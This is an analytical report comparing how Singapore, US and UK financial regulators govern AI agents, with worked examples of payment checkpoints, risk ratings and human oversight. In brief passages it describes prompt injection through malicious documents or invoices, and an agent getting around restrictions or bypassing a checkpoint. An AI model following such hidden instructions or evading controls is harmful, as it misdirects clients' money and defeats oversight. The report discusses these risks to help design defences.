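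For agents, a useful statement of risk appetite would have to be quite specific. A product team can implement "No agent may pay a new recipient without a person's approval" in the payment software, but "We use AI responsibly" is too vague to implement. Directors can set such a rule without understanding how a language model works, because they already decide how much money a junior employee can move alone.

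Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, made a similar comparison in November 2026, arguing that banks and wealth managers must curb agents' autonomy over clients' money and should not give an agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan Nai Lun, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). The comparison is a good starting point, but it probably understates the problem. A portfolio manager who misreads an instruction makes one bad trade and may notice it, while an agent can repeat the mistake across hundreds of accounts within minutes. There is a case for giving the agent tighter limits than the manager, at least on how much it can do in an hour.

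### Finding and rating the firm's AI

The draft called for each firm to keep an accurate and comprehensive inventory of its AI use cases, according to Chambers and Partners. This can take a lot of work. *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance*, an essay by the head of an AI consultancy (Singh, 2026), reports that DBS, Singapore's biggest bank, ran more than 430 AI use cases on over 2,000 models in 2025.

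Agents make an inventory harder to keep. The same agent can do several jobs with different risks, such as answering a client's question and changing the client's address. Its risk also changes when somebody connects a new tool, even if the model stays the same. An entry that gives only the model's name would not show these differences. It would be more useful to list each agent's tasks, tools, access rights and owner, and to update the entry whenever any of these change.

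After identifying where it uses AI, a firm rates how much each use matters. The draft listed three factors to consider: the AI's impact on the firm and its customers, its complexity, and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance includes how much autonomy the AI has and how much people check its work.

A bank might build two agents on the same model. One summarises research reports for analysts, who read the originals before using the summaries. The other approves refunds of card payments. They are about equally complex, but the refund agent scores higher on impact because a wrong refund loses money immediately, and higher on reliance because nobody checks the refund first. If the bank adds a reviewer for refunds above S$500, it can argue for a lower reliance score.

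Banks could abuse that last step, because a reviewer who approves everything lowers the score without lowering the risk. A bank should therefore give credit for human review only if it has evidence that the reviewers catch errors. IMDA's list of risk factors has the same weakness, since firms score themselves under both schemes. Unlike IMDA, MAS can inspect a bank and ask it to justify its ratings.

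### Controls and capabilities

MAS expects firms to identify, assess and manage the risks of an AI system from its design to its retirement. The draft's controls covered areas including data management, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management. Banks know many of these controls from model risk management, the practice of testing, approving and monitoring the models they use.

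Singh describes how DBS connects monitoring to action. A committee must clear AI systems before deployment. If a live service crosses a set threshold on any metric, the bank's systems automatically withdraw the model from production and run it again in a separate environment. This doesn't require staff to notice the problem and decide to act, which matters when a problem starts at night.

Withdrawing an agent is more complicated than withdrawing a model that only produces scores. When a credit-scoring model stops, applications wait in a queue, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may have sold one investment without buying its replacement, or told a client that a payment was on its way when it wasn't. A bank's plan for stopping an agent should therefore also cover who completes or reverses its unfinished work. The plan should set thresholds for the agent's actions, such as the number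 of payments to new recipients, because an agent can produce fluent and mostly accurate text while doing something it shouldn't.

The capabilities in Section 6 depend partly on staff. A bank needs people who can test an agent and understand its failures, and who are independent enough to tell a product team to wait. Smaller firms may struggle to hire them.

### AI from outside suppliers

Financial institutions remain accountable for the AI used in their services, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). IMDA says much the same about deployers in general. A bank therefore can't answer a customer's complaint by blaming its supplier.

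The rule is fair to customers but demanding for the bank, which may be unable to inspect the system or control when its supplier updates the model. MAS supervises the bank, not the developer, so it can influence the developer only through the bank's contract.

This pressure on model developers may still be considerable. A developer can easily ignore one shop that asks for advance notice of updates, but MAS gives every financial institution in Singapore a reason to ask for similar terms. If the developer refuses, a bank can test the model itself after each update or keep using an older version for as long as the supplier allows.

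### Proportionality

The Guidelines cover both a large bank with a trading agent and a small insurance broker whose staff use a chatbot to edit emails. MAS expects firms to apply the Guidelines in proportion to their risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The draft set baseline policies for every firm and added duties for those that integrate AI into their business, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

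A firm's size is a poor guide to the risk its agents pose. A payment company with 20 employees could run an agent that moves more money in a day than a large insurer's agents do in a month. The draft's approach handles this reasonably well because it is based on the firm's activities and the particular use of AI as well as the firm's size. The small company will still find the controls harder to afford, and if it can't supervise the agent properly, the proportionate answer may be to give the agent less to do.

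### From the draft to the final text

MAS consulted on the draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Respondents strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. One of them, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, backed the aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting consumers and markets (ASIFMA (2026)). Firms that must follow guidance usually prefer principles to detailed rules, so their support is only weak evidence that principles are enough.

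The final version covers generative AI and AI agents, as the draft did. MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months, but it now allows 24 months for the life-cycle controls and capabilities.

MAS also plans to consult the sector in 2027 on what guidance for agentic AI would be useful in addition to the Guidelines. Until then, banks have to work out what general expectations, such as human oversight, mean for a system that takes thousands of actions a day. The consultation will probably overlap with the first phase of the Guidelines, so some banks may design their controls for agents just before MAS clarifies what it expects.

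### A checkpoint before every action

SAFR deals with the moment when an agent is about to act. MAS published version 1.0 on 3 July 2026 and version 1.1 in October. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, eight companies took part: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. According to Fintech News Singapore, the paper covers agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders, approve credit applications or take other actions themselves, but not those that only make recommendations for a person to review.

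According to a summary by the software company Treblle, the paper starts from three gaps in firms' current practice. Firms use model risk management to examine a system before deployment and auditors examine it afterwards, but nobody checks its actions as they happen. When an agent needs human input, the usual method is "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. Every institution has also built its own controls, which makes it hard for one firm to rely on another's.

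SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), no action should proceed unless the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. Singh names four parts: a policy engine, a runtime validator, an audit ledger to which the system can only add entries, and an "execution surface", where the action takes effect.

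Under SAFR, software checks every action and refers only some to a person. This puts a human in the loop for those actions and leaves the rest to rules that people wrote in advance. In a passage that the software company Akka quotes, the paper calls traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at the volume and speed of agents.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a company's bank runs an agent that pays the company's suppliers. The agent's mandate allows payments to approved suppliers of up to S$20,000 each and S$100,000 a day in total. Any other payment needs approval from the company's treasurer. The figures are invented, but the order of the steps follows the framework.

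An agent reads an invoice for S$18,500 from an office furniture supplier, matches it with a purchase order and decides to pay. No money can move yet, because the agent doesn't control the payment system directly. It must first declare the payment it intends to make, including the amount, the receiving account and the client it is acting for.

The system then checks the agent's authority by confirming which agent is asking, whether it may make payments for this client, and whether the payment falls within the mandate. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is below S$20,000, so the payment passes. If the agent had tried to buy shares, the request would have failed this check regardless of the agent's reasons.

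Next, the system checks the payment against the current situation. The agent has already paid out S$90,000 today, so this invoice would bring the total to S$108,500, which is over the daily limit. An authority check of the payment alone would have missed this. Payments that exceed the limit need approval, so the system holds the payment and asks the treasurer.

The treasurer should get a deadline and enough information to decide, including the invoice, the purchase order and the reason for the referral. SAFR's criticism of email alerts shows why the deadline matters, since an alert can sit unread while the agent waits or, worse, carries on. If the treasurer doesn't answer in time, the safest result is to refuse the payment, as IMDA recommends when a reviewer is absent. A late payment to a furniture supplier does little harm. For some actions, such as selling an investment in a falling market,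 doing nothing is also costly, so the bank should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.

The treasurer approves, and the payment goes through. SAFR also covers the records that firms keep for review, accountability and remediation when the outcome is unintended. For this payment, a good record would contain the agent's request, the version of the mandate in force, the result of each check, the treasurer's decision and when it was made, and confirmation from the payment system. It should also include requests that the system refused. If an agent tries to pay an unknown account 40 times in one night, someone should investigate even though the attempts caused no loss.

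Suppose the company later discovers that it paid for furniture that never arrived. The record can show whether the agent exceeded its mandate, a check failed, or the treasurer approved a bad invoice. This makes it much easier to decide who should bear the loss, though the record doesn't reliably show why the agent chose to pay.

### What the checkpoint can miss

The checks establish that an agent may do something, but not that it should. A fraudster who takes over an approved supplier's email account could send five false invoices of S$19,000 each, or S$95,000 in total. If the agent made few other payments that day, all five would fall within its mandate. The daily limit would cap the loss but not prevent it. To catch the fraud, the bank would need another check, such as one for recent changes to the supplier's account number.

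The design also depends on the agent being unable to act except through the checkpoint. If someone gives the agent a password to the payment system for convenience, it can bypass the checkpoint. Banks already know this problem from their human staff, and the same solution applies to agents, which is that the payment system should accept instructions only through the approved route.

Referrals may also become too frequent. If a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day, the system refers 1% of them, and each referral takes five minutes to review, reviewers need about 17 hours a day, more than two people's full-time work. Setting the triggers too low will exhaust reviewers and encourage automation bias, while setting them too high loses the protection of human review. SAFR gives banks a place to put the triggers, but each bank still has to find the right level, ideally by looking at which referrals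 led reviewers to change something.

The checkpoint is still valuable, even if it is imperfect, because a payment is very hard to recover once it settles. It also guards against errors that better testing can't rule out, since an agent that passed every test can still misread an unusual invoice.

### A reference approach, not an expectation

Commentators disagree about SAFR's status. PYMNTS writes that MAS "is asking banks" to make these checks. Singh describes SAFR's contents as supervisory expectations and predicts that examiners will test banks against them. But Baker McKenzie points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not prescribe or anticipate what future guidance will contain. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, called SAFR a "potential approach", according to Fintech News Singapore.

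Baker McKenzie is right about the paper's formal status. A bank can ignore SAFR and still meet the Guidelines, as long as it controls its agents well in some other way. Singh's prediction concerns how supervisors behave in practice, and it has some basis. MAS helped to develop the paper, and a bank that has no check before its agents act may find it awkward to explain why. That still falls well short of a duty to install SAFR's components.

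Akka already advertises SAFR as part of its platform. Singh expects about half of the vendors who call their products "SAFR-compliant" to be wrong, and buying such a product does not give a bank regulatory approval. A bank should ask the vendor to show the product blocking a forbidden payment.

MAS also has good reasons to leave SAFR optional for now. The companies that helped write it include banks and payment networks whose existing systems may suit it better than those of smaller rivals. Making their design compulsory could shut out simpler methods that work just as well. Singh argues that the framework resembles what DBS already runs, but this shows only that a large bank can build such controls, not that they reduce losses.

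### What the MindForge toolkit adds

Project MindForge is an industry project under MAS. Its first phase ended in May 2024 with a white paper on the risks and opportunities of generative AI for banks. The second phase brought together 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and other partners. It ended on 20 March 2026 with the AI Risk Management Toolkit, which covers traditional, generative and agentic AI.

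The toolkit's main document is an "operationalisation handbook" with practical advice on running an AI risk programme, and a supplement contains case studies (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026)). Linklaters describe a separate handbook for executives as suitable for firms at any stage of AI adoption. The operationalisation handbook's sections correspond to those of the draft Guidelines, so a risk manager can read what MAS expects and then look up how other firms do it.

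The toolkit helps more with organizing the oversight of an agent than with controlling its individual actions. A bank can use it to set up an inventory, assign responsibilities and plan testing before building anything like SAFR's checkpoint. It is likely to help firms without a large AI team most, since they would otherwise have to invent a process or pay a consultant for one. But the consortium is mostly big institutions, and their case studies may describe practices that need more staff and systems than a small firm has.

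AI agents were still an emerging topic when the toolkit came out. The industry plans to update the handbook, and a working group is to develop frameworks for agentic AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit for Banks*.

### Using the documents together

IMDA's framework still applies to banks as voluntary advice. Its four dimensions are bounding risks, human accountability, technical controls and user responsibility. It overlaps with the MAS documents on many points, and the table shows what a bank can take from each.

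| Document | Status for a bank | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary advice for every sector | Designing an agent: its tools, identity, permissions, approval points and information for users |
| MAS Guidelines | Supervisory guidance, in phases from October 2027 | Governing AI across the whole firm: board oversight, inventory, risk ratings and suppliers |
| MindForge toolkit | Industry handbooks and case studies | Putting those processes into practice |
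| SAFR | Optional reference approach | Checking and recording an agent's actions as they happen |

Bank of Singapore's agents, which draft memos on the source of a client's wealth, illustrate how the documents can be used together. IMDA's framework explains why the bank lets the agents start only from a fixed workflow and has people validate the result. Under the Guidelines, the bank would also list the agents in its inventory, rate their risk and make a senior manager answerable for it. The rating should not be low just because the agents only write memos, since a memo that misses suspicious income could lead the bank to accept a money launderer as a client, which would break binding law. The toolkit could help the bank rate the agents' risk and test them.

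SAFR is less useful here because the agents do not move money. Even so, Singh lists the review of wealth-management documents among version 1.0's use cases. A checkpoint could confirm that an agent opens only the relevant client's files and record which ones it read. If the bank later allowed the agents to open accounts as well as write memos, the checkpoint would matter far more.

The central bank, MAS, mainly adds supervision. IMDA tells organisations to assess their agents' risks, but nobody inspects the assessments. MAS has set dates and made boards responsible, and it can check whether firms have done the work. It also looks at the firm as a whole. A bank might judge each of 50 agents acceptable on its own and still depend too heavily on the single model behind all of them, which only a complete inventory would reveal.

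IMDA recommends software-enforced limits and approval before irreversible actions. SAFR adds technical precision by describing where in the system these checks belong and what should pass through them. Companies outside finance could use the same design for agents that delete data or sign contracts.

The documents are less suited to agents that belong to customers. A bank can inventory its own agents and set their permissions, but it can do neither for an assistant that a customer has installed. Goh (2026) reported in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that MAS is developing a separate "know your agent" protocol for exchanging trusted information with such agents.

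## United States: agent standards and bank supervision

American agencies treat AI agents in general separately from agents in banks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, is working with industry on how agents should identify themselves and connect to other systems. Bank supervisors rely mainly on the laws and inspections that already apply to banks. One supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including agents. Neither the standards work nor the framework creates new legal duties for companies that use agents.

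### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, agents could already work for hours on their own, write code, manage calendars and shop, but their usefulness depended on how well they could interact with outside systems and internal data. NIST warned that without reliable agents and common ways to connect them, companies might build incompatible products and customers might be slow to adopt agents.

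CAISI supports industry-developed standards and American leadership in international standards bodies. It encourages community-maintained open-source protocols. It also promotes research on agent security and identity.

An industry-led programme will probably make most progress on problems that companies share. Companies that sell agents and companies that run websites both lose money if their systems can't connect. They have less reason to write a standard on telling customers that an agent is handling their complaint, because that mostly benefits the customers. NIST also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims. The initiative therefore doesn't replace advice like Singapore's on which tasks to give an agent.

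NIST took comments on agent security until 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity until 2 April. CAISI planned to hold listening sessions from April on what holds back AI adoption in particular sectors, including finance, health care and education. The obstacles are likely to differ by sector. A hospital may hesitate because an agent would need access to patient records, while a bank may hesitate because it couldn't show an examiner why the agent made a payment. NIST also promised research and guidelines in the months after the launch.

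NIST's standards are voluntary, but bank supervisors can draw on them when examining banks. In 2023, the OCC published procedures for examining banks' cybersecurity that align with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, according to ICBA's *OCC Releases Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program* (2023). Supervisors could do the same with a future NIST standard for agents.

### Identity and authorisation

In the concept paper, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory considers how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Identity concerns which agent is making a request, and authorisation is what that agent may do.

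Suppose an employee wants an agent to check her payslips for errors and gives it her password. The payroll system can't distinguish the agent from the employee, so the agent gets all her rights, including the right to change the account that receives her salary. If something goes wrong, the log shows only her name. To stop the agent, she has to change her password.

Existing standards solve part of this problem for ordinary apps. OAuth, for example, lets a person give an app limited access to an account without revealing the password. To use it with an agent, the company could register the agent under its own name. The employee would then sign in and allow the agent to read her payslips for one day. An authorisation server would issue a token, a kind of digital pass, that records the agent, the employee and the permission. The payroll system would check the token at every request and refuse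 any attempt to change her bank details. The company could cancel the token without locking the employee out.

This works less well when nobody knows in advance what the agent will need. An app usually makes the same few requests, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and people may give it broad permissions to avoid interruptions. An agent may also pass part of the job to another agent, which should get a narrower token of its own. A valid token also doesn't protect against prompt injection. If a malicious document contains instructions to send the payslips elsewhere, the payroll system still receives an authorised request from an authorised agent to read them. Better identity standards would limit the damage from such an attack and make it easier to trace, but a company would still need other defences to prevent it.

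### Why the model guidance leaves agents out

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan or which transactions look suspicious. From 2011, American banks followed model risk management guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a shorter list of principles, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13.

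The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition includes credit-scoring models but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The document also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

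There are good technical reasons for the exclusion. To validate a credit-scoring model, a bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. An agent produces a series of actions instead of an estimate, it may act differently on the same input, and its supplier may update it during testing. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had argued that the 2011 guidance suited such systems poorly and delayed their use, PYMNTS reported. The institute's members benefit from lighter rules, but it is right that the usual validation methods are hard to apply to agents.

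Critics objected to the gap this left. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but that removing it without a replacement was dangerous. However, a footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), says that a bank's own risk management practices should guide its controls for any system the document doesn't cover. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* likewise holds that banks must still deal with the risks of agents. The exclusion therefore means that a bank doesn't have to apply the procedures for a credit-scoring model to an agent, but it doesn't permit the bank to leave the agent uncontrolled.

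The agencies expect the bulletin to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. The OCC (2026) counted 961 banks under its supervision, of which only 54 had more than $10 billion in assets. The guidance is therefore aimed mainly at fewer than 6% of these banks, though they include the largest in the country.

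In April, the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) explains that such a request imposes no rules and gathers views before regulators decide whether to act. By June, examiners were already raising AI in routine examinations, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also quoted Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying that banks relied on existing risk management frameworks to guide their use of AI.

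Banks were still cautious with agents. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* describes an OCC risk report that found a "measured approach", with people involved in most workflows and most uses in productivity and customer service. But the OCC thought banks might extend generative and agentic AI to material financial decisions. It was "actively reviewing" its guidance and expectations, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

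### "Super Intelligence" and the six pillars

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, introduces the framework that followed. The OCC takes the term from Executive Order 14434 of autumn 2026 and uses it for the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The name is misleading to readers who know it from debates about AI that far surpasses human ability. Under the OCC's definition, an ordinary fraud-detection model can count as Super Intelligence and bring a bank within the framework.

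The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It is more applicable to generative and agentic AI, while the principles of Bulletin 2026-13 continue to apply to other AI models. A bank that uses a traditional model to score loan applications and an agent to collect applicants' documents would apply the bulletin's principles to the model and could expect examiners to consult the new framework for the agent. If the agent also acts on the score, such as by sending out rejections, someone has to review the two together, because separate reviews could find both sound and miss that the agent treats a borderline score as a refusal.

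The OCC groups sixteen components into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
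| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Detecting failures, containing them and recovering | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge |

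Most of these components are familiar to banks, and the framework adds a description of how AI changes each one. Under the first component, for example, a bank may write down what an agent is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the record may also cover "who or what" can start the agent. If another agent can start it, limiting which employees can use it offers little protection.

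The bank may update this record after a material change, such as when an agent that answers questions about card fees gains the ability to refund them.

Under cybersecurity, an agent's permissions and tools may count as part of the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could get in. Removing an unused tool therefore improves security even if the tool has no known fault. Under operational resilience, the bank may test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and continue the work by other means. This component also covers outside agents that customers send through the bank's channels.

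Suppliers have their own component and are also covered by separate guidance on third-party risk. On 11 September 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration proposed replacing their 2023 version of that guidance with a less prescriptive one. Banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Singapore's MAS takes much the same position on third-party AI.

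### A simple agent can be the riskier one

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests that banks classify risk by these consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how far the bank has handed a decision or action over to the system), rather than by technical sophistication.

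In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster, the relevant factors could include reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, the scope of permissions and links to other systems. The table applies several of these factors to the OCC's example. Its entries are illustrative, since the details would depend on the bank.

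| Factor | Simple agent that starts transactions | Advanced model that drafts documents |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Money goes to the wrong account | A colleague receives a poor draft |
| Reversibility | The bank may not recover the money | The colleague can rewrite the draft |
| Autonomy | It may act without approval | A person decides whether to use the text |
| Permissions | Access to the payment system | Access to selected internal documents |
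| Explainability | High, since staff can read the rules | Low, since nobody can fully trace how the model chose its words |

The simple agent does better only on explainability, which would help little after a large mistaken payment. A bank that reviewed only its models could also overlook this agent, because Bulletin 2026-13 doesn't count software as a model if it follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. The OCC's approach may therefore be most useful for drawing attention to simple programs with a lot of authority.

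Sophistication still affects risk when two agents have the same permissions. A rules-based payment agent makes the same mistake every time, so a tester who finds it can usually correct the rule. An agent built on a language model might pay a thousand invoices correctly and then follow an instruction hidden in the next one. Its greater ability may also help it get around a restriction. The OCC's autonomy and explainability factors cover some of these differences, but a bank shouldn't conclude from the example that the type of technology is irrelevant.

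Drafting can also have serious consequences. If staff send the model's letters to customers in debt without reading them, an error about a repayment date could harm thousands of people. The bank should base its rating on how staff actually use the drafts.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Tiers save effort because a bank can set controls once for a group of similar uses. They can also hide differences within a group, and a product team has an incentive to argue for a lower tier. The framework also has a component on internal audit and independent challenge, through which someone outside the product team can question the rating.

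### What counts as human oversight

The OCC uses "human in the loop" in the usual sense, but its definition of a human on the loop is fairly demanding. According to Morrison Foerster, that person must actively monitor the system and have the authority and practical ability to intervene.

The appropriate level of human involvement depends on factors such as consequences, autonomy, reversibility and the volume of work. High volume makes it impractical for a person to approve each action, but monitoring also becomes less effective as an agent speeds up. Suppose an agent makes 200 transfers an hour, and the person watching it needs only six minutes to notice a fault and stop it. About 20 faulty transfers will go out first. If they average $5,000, the bank will have sent about $100,000 to the wrong places.

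The bank could slow the agent down, limit the total it can send in ten minutes or hold transfers briefly before release. These measures would let the monitor intervene in practice, which a dashboard alone may not.

Monitoring may need to cover rare events as well as average performance. An agent that makes a serious error in 1% of payments has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test payments without one (0.99^300). If the bank then lets the agent make 10,000 payments a month, the bank can expect around 100 serious errors a month. Successful tests are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem, especially for an agent that handles many payments. A bank can reduce the risk by testing the situations most likely to cause harm, such as altered invoices, and by starting with a low limit on each payment.

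Banks may also need to test and validate agents more often than traditional models, because a supplier can change the underlying model between annual reviews. Morrison Foerster lists the rate of change, inconsistent behaviour and reliance on continuously updated outside models among the reasons a bank may adapt its usual practice.

### Why AI is not a separate risk category

Banks sort risks into categories such as credit, operational and compliance risk, each with its own specialists, limits and reports. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. It reasons that AI can introduce, amplify or change risks within the existing categories, and that banks should manage those risks there.

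An agent that approves bad loans creates credit risk, one that pays the same bill twice creates operational risk, and one that unlawfully turns down applicants creates compliance risk. A bank already has people who understand each of these risks. If it moved all these risks to an AI department, the lending team might stop feeling responsible for the quality of loans that an agent approves, and the bank might count the same loss twice in its reports. A separate AI category would also start arguments about which products count as AI and give teams a reason to keep their products out of it.

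This approach has a weakness when one cause affects several categories, such as when a bank's lending, fraud and customer service agents all depend on the same outside model. The OCC partly addresses this by suggesting that the framework can help identify how AI risk spreads between categories, and internal reports may include such concentrations. But the OCC does not require banks to add up their AI risk or define a separate risk appetite for AI.

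A bank's board may still set such a risk appetite if it finds one useful. MAS asks more of firms in Singapore, expecting boards and senior managers to oversee AI risk across the firm. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since an American bank that keeps the complete inventory described in the OCC's framework would have most of the information it needs to spot a shared dependence. The OCC's refusal to create a separate category seems right, as long as banks keep that inventory.

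### What an examiner can do with the framework

The framework is a resource for examiners and sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Banks don't have to use it to assess their own AI, and it contains no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The wording reflects this. A bank "may" document an agent's purpose, and its controls "could" increase. MAS, in contrast, tells firms what it expects and by when.

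Guidance addressed directly to American banks also has limited force. The OCC's rule on guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces, bars the agency from taking enforcement action or issuing a "matter requiring attention" (a formal criticism that calls for correction) against a bank for failing to comply with guidance. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of safe and sound practice when discussing how a bank could comply with the law.

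An examiner might find that a bank's agent can change customers' contact details and that the bank keeps no record of the changes. The framework may have prompted the examiner to ask about records, but the examiner can't criticise the bank for departing from it and needs another basis, such as a breach of law or an unsafe practice. Newsroom America reports that the OCC still expects banks to conduct all their activities safely, soundly and lawfully, including those that involve new technology.

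Other OCC policies determine how easily the examiner can take that further step. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC revised its approach to enforcement and to matters requiring attention in 2026 to focus both on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance. The OCC may also act against a large or complex bank over practices that would not lead to the same response at a community bank. The case for these changes is that examiners and banks can otherwise spend much time on paperwork that has little to do with whether a bank is sound.

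Before the framework came out, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The objection is especially strong for agents, because an agent with excessive permissions may work well for months and then cause a large loss in an hour. An examiner who has to show that a weakness is material may struggle to do so before anything has gone wrong, when fixing it would cost the bank least. The policies' effect on the supervision of agents will depend largely on whether examiners treat the harm an agent could do as material or wait for evidence of actual harm.

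Banks may follow the framework anyway, because examiners can draw questions from it and preparing an answer is easier than explaining why there isn't one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, even concluded that the old model guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, despite its label, according to American Banker. The OCC has now stated the limits of its documents much more explicitly, so a bank has better grounds to object if an examiner treats the framework as a checklist.

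### Banks, small banks and the states

The banking industry's main request has been to avoid a second set of rules. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) recommended a federal approach to AI that would replace differing state laws without imposing duplicate or inconsistent requirements on banks. American Banker reported that the American Bankers Association also welcomed Bulletin 2026-13 for allowing for responsible innovation. The OCC's framework fits these preferences well because it uses existing risk categories and adds no duties.

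Some outside the industry also favour existing methods. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued before the framework appeared that examiners had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance had stopped short of setting rules. This is persuasive for access controls, audit trails and payment limits, which examiners have checked for decades. It is less persuasive for judging whether an agent will resist a malicious instruction or behave the same way after an update, which requires technical knowledge that the older tools don't supply.

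The OCC tells examiners to consider a community bank's size, complexity and risk profile, along with the consequences and autonomy of its AI. It supervises 695 banks with less than $1 billion in assets, and many of these will probably buy agents instead of building them. Such a bank may have nobody who can test the product. It can still ask the supplier for a version without permission to make payments, or have an employee approve every transaction, which is more practical when there are only a few dozen a day.

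*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of American banks, while the banks under the OCC hold 67% of the industry's assets. In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published its own guide for examining AI, with suggested questions, documents to request and risk tiers. Two banks that buy the same agent could therefore face different questions about it depending on who supervises them. A supplier that sells to both would benefit from keeping one thorough record of the agent's permissions, tests and failures that each bank can use to answer its examiner.

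## United Kingdom: existing financial rules applied to agents

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of nearly 45,000 British financial firms, according to the FCA's *Our perimeter*. It has no rules specifically for AI and plans none. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, confirmed this in December 2025, explaining that the technology changes "every three to six months", according to GLACIS, a vendor that publishes guides to AI regulation. The FCA instead applies the duties that firms already owe, whatever technology they use.

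When a British bank asks how to govern an agent, the FCA refers it mainly to existing, binding law, and its 2026 publications mostly explain how that law applies. Supervisors in Singapore and the United States also rely on existing law, but their documents about AI are not binding.

### The argument against AI-specific rules

The FCA's duties concern how a firm treats its customers, so they apply whether an AI agent or an employee causes a customer to lose her savings. The customer is equally badly off in either case. In *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, Davies summarises the approach as regulating activities, not technologies. This approach also avoids the need to define an agent.

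Detailed rules also take a long time to introduce. Singapore's AI guidelines for finance will take almost three years from first draft to full effect. If Rathi is right about the pace of change, the technology will have changed at least five times by then. Britain's existing duties applied to the first agent that any bank launched. UKTN's *Landmark review of AI in finance presents warning of risk* (2026) reported that Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, said relying on these duties had been "critical" to keeping pace.

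This is a strong argument, but general duties leave a firm unsure how much control is enough. They also bind only FCA-regulated firms, which excludes some of the technology companies building agents for consumers.

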